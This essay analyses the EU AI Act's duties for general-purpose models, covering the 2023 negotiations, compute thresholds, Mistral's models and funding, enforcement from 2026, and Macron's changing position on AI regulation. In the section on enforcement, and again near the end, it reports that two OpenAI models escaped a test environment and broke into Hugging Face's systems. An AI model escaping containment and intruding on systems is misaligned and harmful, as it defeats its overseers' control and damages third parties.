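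Spain added this to a new Council of the EU draft on 28 November, with what it called "only very limited obligations". A model would count as a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^26 operations or it had 10,000 business users in the EU. Developers could show compliance through an approved code or other adequate means, which might include self-regulation. Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue* reported that France still insisted on "regulated self-regulation" while others were more flexible. Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate* reported that the ambassadors approved the mandate for the last round on 1 December.

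Within the week, a new draft dated 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), cut the computing threshold to 10^25 and removed the automatic test based on business users. It added adversarial testing for models above the threshold. The rules for other models became lighter, because the duty to evaluate a model by standardised methods now applied only to systemic-risk models, and open-source developers gained an exemption. Parliament thus got a stricter regime for the largest models, while the developers that France wanted to protect got easier rules for the rest.

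### The December deal

Negotiators settled the rules for models in the first 22 hours of a session that ended late on 8 December. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". It did in principle, since the duties bind developers and the Commission can fine them, but negotiators dropped much of Article 28b. The law does not require any set level of interpretability or corrigibility, and developers of ordinary models do not have to register them in an EU database or run a programme to reduce risks.

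Every provider of a general-purpose model still has to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers of open-source models don't have to provide the documentation or inform downstream firms if they publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. They must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models that present a systemic risk.

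The law presumes that a model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the same category on other grounds, such as its number of business users. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

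The December deal kept codes but changed their role. A provider can follow a code of practice to show that it meets its duties, or it must show compliance another way. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, more than Parliament had asked for. According to the Council of the EU's summary of January 2024, the Commission could not impose fines in the first year after the rules began to apply, and providers of models already on the market had two years to comply.

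| | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Risk reduction, data checks, safety levels, documentation, registration | Model card | Documentation, information for downstream firms, copyright policy, training summary |
| Most capable models | No extra duties | No extra duties | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Open-source models | Covered | No exemption mentioned | Partly exempt, unless systemic risk |
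| Codes | Not a substitute for duties | Main instrument | One way to show compliance |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of turnover | None at first | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

In *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, Breton (2023) celebrated the deal by mocking those who had said "let developers self-regulate", and blamed companies backed by non-EU countries. He did not mention that France, his own country, had proposed much the same thing with Germany and Italy three weeks earlier.

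### What the threshold meant for Mistral

The figure of 10^25 is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer. (Agence Europe took it for a speed.) One can estimate the total for a language model from its size and its training data. For each token, a word or piece of a word, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. So:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

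The largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in July 2023, has about 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens of text. Training it took roughly 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations, about a twelfth of the threshold. A model of the same size would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

Mistral's 2023 models were much smaller. The one it released in September had about 7 billion parameters and would have needed about 240 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Mixtral, released in December, had about 47 billion parameters but used only about 13 billion for each token, so it would have needed around 130 trillion. Mistral didn't publish its token counts, but nobody was training on nearly that much text in 2023.

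Neither model would therefore have crossed the threshold, and Mistral released both under an open licence. Under the final rules, the provider of models like these would need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, rather than everything listed in Article 28b. The deal that Macron attacked in Toulouse would thus have placed few demands on Mistral's existing products.

To compete with OpenAI, Mistral had to expect to build models large enough to cross the 10^25 threshold. A model with 300 billion parameters would do so when trained on about 5.6 trillion tokens. A closed model would also lose the open-source exemption, whatever its size. The Council's earlier threshold of 10^26 would have let Mistral use ten times as much training compute before the heavier duties applied.

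### France's vote in February 2024

The member states still had to approve the deal. In January, France and Germany pressed for looser rules on the most powerful models, and the office of the French economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, called for more talks with Parliament, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy*. Italy and Austria also had doubts, and together the four countries could have blocked the law.

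Wissing, who had become isolated within his coalition, then announced on 30 January that Germany would support the text. Bertuzzi (2024) wrote in *EU countries give crucial nod to first-of-a-kind Artificial Intelligence law* that this tipped the balance decisively against Paris. On 2 February the ambassadors, including France's, approved the Act unanimously.

An unnamed EU diplomat told Reuters that France had attached "strict conditions". France wanted to balance transparency with business secrets and to have the high-risk rules applied without administrative overload. The French finance ministry said, "The French position has become favourable because we have been heard." According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, France had obtained regular updates of the systemic-risk threshold and a recital protecting business secrecy. Open Future's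 *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), however, says that France "backed down" on the threshold, which it considered too low, and on the copyright summary, which it considered too broad.

France may have won two changes to the text between the drafts of 6 December and 26 January. In the first draft the Commission could change the threshold, and in the second it had to adapt it as technology advanced. The recital on the training summary, which hadn't mentioned trade secrets, now covered them. Both changes were in the text a week before the vote, so they can't have been last-minute concessions to France for dropping its opposition. The threshold itself stayed at 10^25, and the summary stayed compulsory.

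A declaration accompanied the vote, and France had other ways to press its case. Bertuzzi counted around 20 pieces of secondary legislation that the Commission still had to issue, and seconded national experts would make up a good part of the AI Office's staff. The finance ministry said it intended to be "very closely involved" in the office's work, and France offered to host the office.

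## What has happened since the law was agreed

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until a year later. By December 2026, the rules had been enforceable for only four months, a short time in which to test Macron's prediction that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer makes.

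### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from a model's provider, evaluate the model, order corrections and impose fines. The Commission can also make a provider withdraw a model, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

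The AI Office started with the mildest of these powers. On 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been "very cooperative" until then and now expects companies to have their documentation ready. The AI Office also opened a channel for complaints from companies that build on a model and think its provider has told them too little. In 2023 Parliament had worried that such companies had no leverage over developers.

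The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

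The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, took effect six days before the Commission gained its new powers. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for foundation models or their enforcement. In November 2025, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany had asked for a delay to the high-risk rules.

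The EU now enforces rules on AI technology itself, but most of the rules for banks that use AI to score loan applicants will not apply until the end of 2027. This is nearly the reverse of what Macron wanted in 2023, when he asked Europe to regulate uses of AI and not the technology.

### Who signed the code of practice

The Commission published the code of practice on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Mistral signed all three. So did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Aleph Alpha, according to the list the Commission published that August. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the law. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

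The duties bind Mistral whether it signs the code or not, and following the code may be the cheapest way to show compliance, so its signature doesn't prove that the duties are light. A week before the code came out, Mistral joined dozens of other European companies in asking the Commission to suspend the Act's main obligations for two years, including those for models. The Commission still applied the model duties on schedule.

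### Mistral's money

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion in a funding round led by Samsung. Mistral called it the largest round ever raised by a European technology firm, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI lève un montant record de 3 milliards d'euros* (2026). The amount is almost thirty times what Mistral had raised when Mensch complained to Macron at VivaTech.

| Mistral's main funding rounds | Amount | The AI Act at the time |
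|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | Parliament votes for Article 28b |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Negotiators reach a deal |
| June 2024 | €600 million | Text approved, not yet in force |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | Model duties apply, without enforcement |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Commission can enforce the duties |

Investors put more money into Mistral at every stage, so they probably didn't think the Act would ruin it. They might have invested even more without the Act, though. Mistral's growth may also owe a lot to the US government's power to cut off access to American models, which makes a European supplier more attractive. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic took them offline. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said in SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge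 AI* that this showed how other countries "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position". Samsung's round closed less than three months after the ban.

Even €3 billion is small by American standards. OpenAI announced a single round of $40 billion in March 2025.

Aleph Alpha's change of strategy only weakly supports Macron's warning. The company, one of the two that France and Germany had tried to protect, moved away from competing with the big developers almost a year before the model duties applied, and its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, gave a commercial reason. He told Bloomberg in September 2024 that having a European language model was not enough of a business, and said the returns didn't justify the investment.

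### Whether Mistral has crossed the threshold

Mistral's 2023 models were far below the 10^25 operations at which the law presumes systemic risk. Its later ones are not. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters. Using the same estimate of six operations per parameter and token, it would reach the threshold at

10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.23 × 10^11) ≈ 1.36 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 13.6 trillion. Mistral didn't publish the number of tokens, but Meta trained a model it released that same week on about 15 trillion, so the figure is within reach. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated that Mistral Large 2 took about twice the threshold.

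It is harder to tell whether Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, crossed the threshold. It has 675 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion for each token, so it would have had to train on about 41 trillion tokens to get there. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, each of which can do about 10^15 operations a second. Training runs typically achieve perhaps 40% of that, or 1.2 × 10^18 operations a second for the whole cluster, so the model would have crossed the threshold after about 97 days. A run of that length is plausible, but Mistral has not said how long it took.

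The answer matters more for Large 3 than for Large 2. Large 2 was on the market before August 2025, so Mistral has a grace period until August 2027 to bring it into line. Large 3 came out after the duties began to apply. Mistral released it under an open licence, which would exempt it from the documentation duties only if the model doesn't present a systemic risk. Either way, Mistral can no longer count on being too small for the heavier rules. It also has far more money to comply with them than it had in 2023.

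### Europe, the United States and China

Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 counted 40 notable AI models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from Europe. Private investment in AI that year came to about $109 billion in the United States, $9 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. These figures show the gap before the model duties applied. The comparison with China suggests that private investment isn't the only factor, though the investment figure leaves out state money and large technology companies' spending on their own research.

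Europe still trailed the leading AI developers in 2026. SecurityWeek named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as three of the most powerful AI companies at the G7 summit in June, and none of them belongs to an EU company. At the same meeting Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, urged the democracies to make sure they produced the second most capable AI as well as the most capable, which implied that China was in second place and Europe wasn't in contention.

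Taken literally, Macron's prediction that Europe would regulate things it no longer produces has not come true. Mistral trains large models, and Black Forest Labs in Germany makes image-generation models. If he meant the most capable models, Europe does regulate models it doesn't produce, but it didn't produce them in 2023 either.

### Why these figures can't isolate the law's effect

Measuring the Act's effect would require knowing how Europe would have fared without it. Britain is the nearest comparison because it has no equivalent duties for models, but British developers who sell in the EU are still subject to the Act. Britain also differs from the EU in its capital markets, universities and relationship with American technology companies.

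The law's effects also have no clear starting date. Companies and investors had known about the draft since 2021 and about duties for foundation models since 2023, so they could have changed their plans years before anyone had to comply. A comparison of Europe before and after August 2025 would miss those earlier decisions and include the effects of unrelated events.

Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) presents a paper by Yoshua Bengio and others on countries that can neither build frontier models nor get the hardware to train them. It warns that such countries will have to choose between "dependence and weakness". Chips and the money to buy them would have been scarce in Europe under any law, but the supply and price of electricity vary within the EU. France has a surplus from its nuclear plants, and Macron offered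 investors 35 sites for data centres in 2025, but a developer elsewhere in Europe may pay much more for power.

Other rules also make the AI Act's effects harder to judge. Meta kept some of its multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) out of the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, but its main dispute at the time was over data protection. Europeans lost access to Anthropic's newest models in 2026 because of a US government order.

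Developers' spending since August 2025 to comply with the rules for foundation models would be the most direct evidence, but companies don't usually report it separately from their other legal and engineering costs. In 2021 the Commission forecast that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus a few thousand euros for verification. That forecast concerned high-risk uses because the draft law had no rules for foundation models yet.

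A rough example shows why company size matters so much. If the duties kept ten lawyers and engineers busy full time, at €150,000 each a year, they would cost €1.5 million a year. That is 1.4% of what Mistral raised in June 2023, but only 0.05% of its September 2026 round. If the true figure is close to this, Macron's worry was much more reasonable for new developers than for Mistral today. It may still be reasonable for future startups, and these statistics don't include companies that were never founded.

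### Macron from the Paris summit to the G7

Macron's position changed while the rules were coming into force. In February 2025 he hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series that began with Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety. *France’s AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a shift from safety to adoption and says Macron wanted to convey optimism. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, is harsher and calls the result "boosterism".

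Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, announced €109 billion of private investment in France, much of it for data centres. He promised to simplify regulation and said that Europe had to "synchronize with the rest of the world". That sounds like his 2023 complaint about Europe regulating first. But his examples were authorisations and clinical trials, and he didn't mention the duties for models. He also promised to keep protecting copyright and children, so he was not calling for an end to rules.

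By June 2026 Macron was asking for more AI rules. At the G7 summit in Évian he called for AI to be "better regulated", according to Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA*, and argued that this had to happen internationally. Digi.no's *Macron* reports that he wanted this because advanced systems could fall into the hands of authoritarian regimes or of individuals who threaten digital security. He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, the most capable ones, but criticised the ban on foreign users as "strictly nationalist". He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

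Days later Macron was back at VivaTech, three years after his exchange with Mensch. According to Lellouche (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*, Macron warned that Europeans would become consumers of "a technology made by others", the outcome he had predicted in 2023. This time his remedy was to ask Europeans to prefer European technology.

### November 2026

According to La Télé's *Macron veut interdire l’IA aux enfants en cas de risque* (2026), Macron told the newspaper Les Echos on 9 November that companies would accept the principle of auditing and certifying models before children use them, and that AI uses that put children at risk should be banned. He added, "We are creating the beginning of a regulation of frontier AI." He said France would push for a European regulation and then press the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same. In December 2023 he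 had objected to Europe regulating before its rivals did.

That day he also brought together about fifty political leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video, to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The meeting produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), whose signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, with independent evaluation. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build in ways of shutting a model down, even during training or internal use. On this point the declaration is closer to Parliament's Article 28b than to the paper France signed in November 2023, because there is no "use" to regulate while a company is still training a model.

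The declaration, however, has no sanctions, sets no common limit on acceptable risk and doesn't mention the AI Act. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, while Stanciuc counts six governments and ten companies. The United States took part but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Germany and Italy, France's partners in 2023, are on neither list.

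The children's charter followed on 10 November. The Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026) sets out common principles and a programme of independent research, with an annex on evaluating models. Its commitments are voluntary, according to EconoTimes' *Macron Urges Bans on AI Uses That Put Children at Risk* (2026), though a French expert panel recommended checks on consumer generative AI before it reaches the market. The president's office said the charter should inform debates on new laws in France and the EU.

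AI investment remained on the agenda. On 13 November, European leaders met Mensch and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in Dublin to discuss how to build an AI industry while developing the technology responsibly, as Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026) reported. On 3 December, Macron again called for more public and private money for AI and warned companies against replacing junior staff with language models, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026).

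### A reversal or a response to new systems

All this can be read as a reversal by Macron. Requiring a model to be checked before anyone may give it to children is partly a rule about a use, but "frontier AI" is defined by what a model can do, whatever people use it for. He has also dropped his objection to Europe regulating first.

One argument is that Macron changed his mind because AI systems had changed. The models of 2023 mostly wrote text when someone asked them to. By the time he spoke to Les Echos, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems on their own, and the US government had treated a commercial model as a security risk. Changing his mind in response would not be inconsistent. He had also said in 2023 that rules written then would soon be obsolete, and had called for wider talks with Britain and the United States.

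But Parliament's text, and in part the French, German and Italian paper, had already treated the model itself as a source of risk before the new incidents made the point more urgent. In La Télé's report of the interview, Macron also doesn't say that his earlier principle was wrong or that the AI Act's duties for models were right.

Macron's position has changed much more clearly on what to regulate than on how to regulate it. Having companies promise to follow common standards, with no sanctions at first, is roughly what France proposed in November 2023. If France now backs binding duties for frontier models beyond those in the Act, the reversal will be hard to deny. Macron may not make that decision, because his term ends in 2027.

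### Mistral's objection to the new calls for rules

Mistral has been more suspicious than Macron of the new enthusiasm for regulation. In June 2026 Mensch attacked his American competitors' "marketing of fear" and said OpenAI and Anthropic wanted rules to stop others from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). In September, a week after the Samsung round, Mistral accused some companies of using the period "to strengthen their market position", Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) reported.

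The motive is plausible, for the same reason that Macron's 2023 argument about new firms was. It is a reason to look closely at who would bear a rule's cost, and perhaps to exempt smaller models, as the Act does. It doesn't show that the risks are invented, because a company can gain from a rule that is also needed. Mistral also still has its own commercial interest in lighter rules. Eight weeks after its September statement, it signed the Paris declaration alongside OpenAI and Anthropic.
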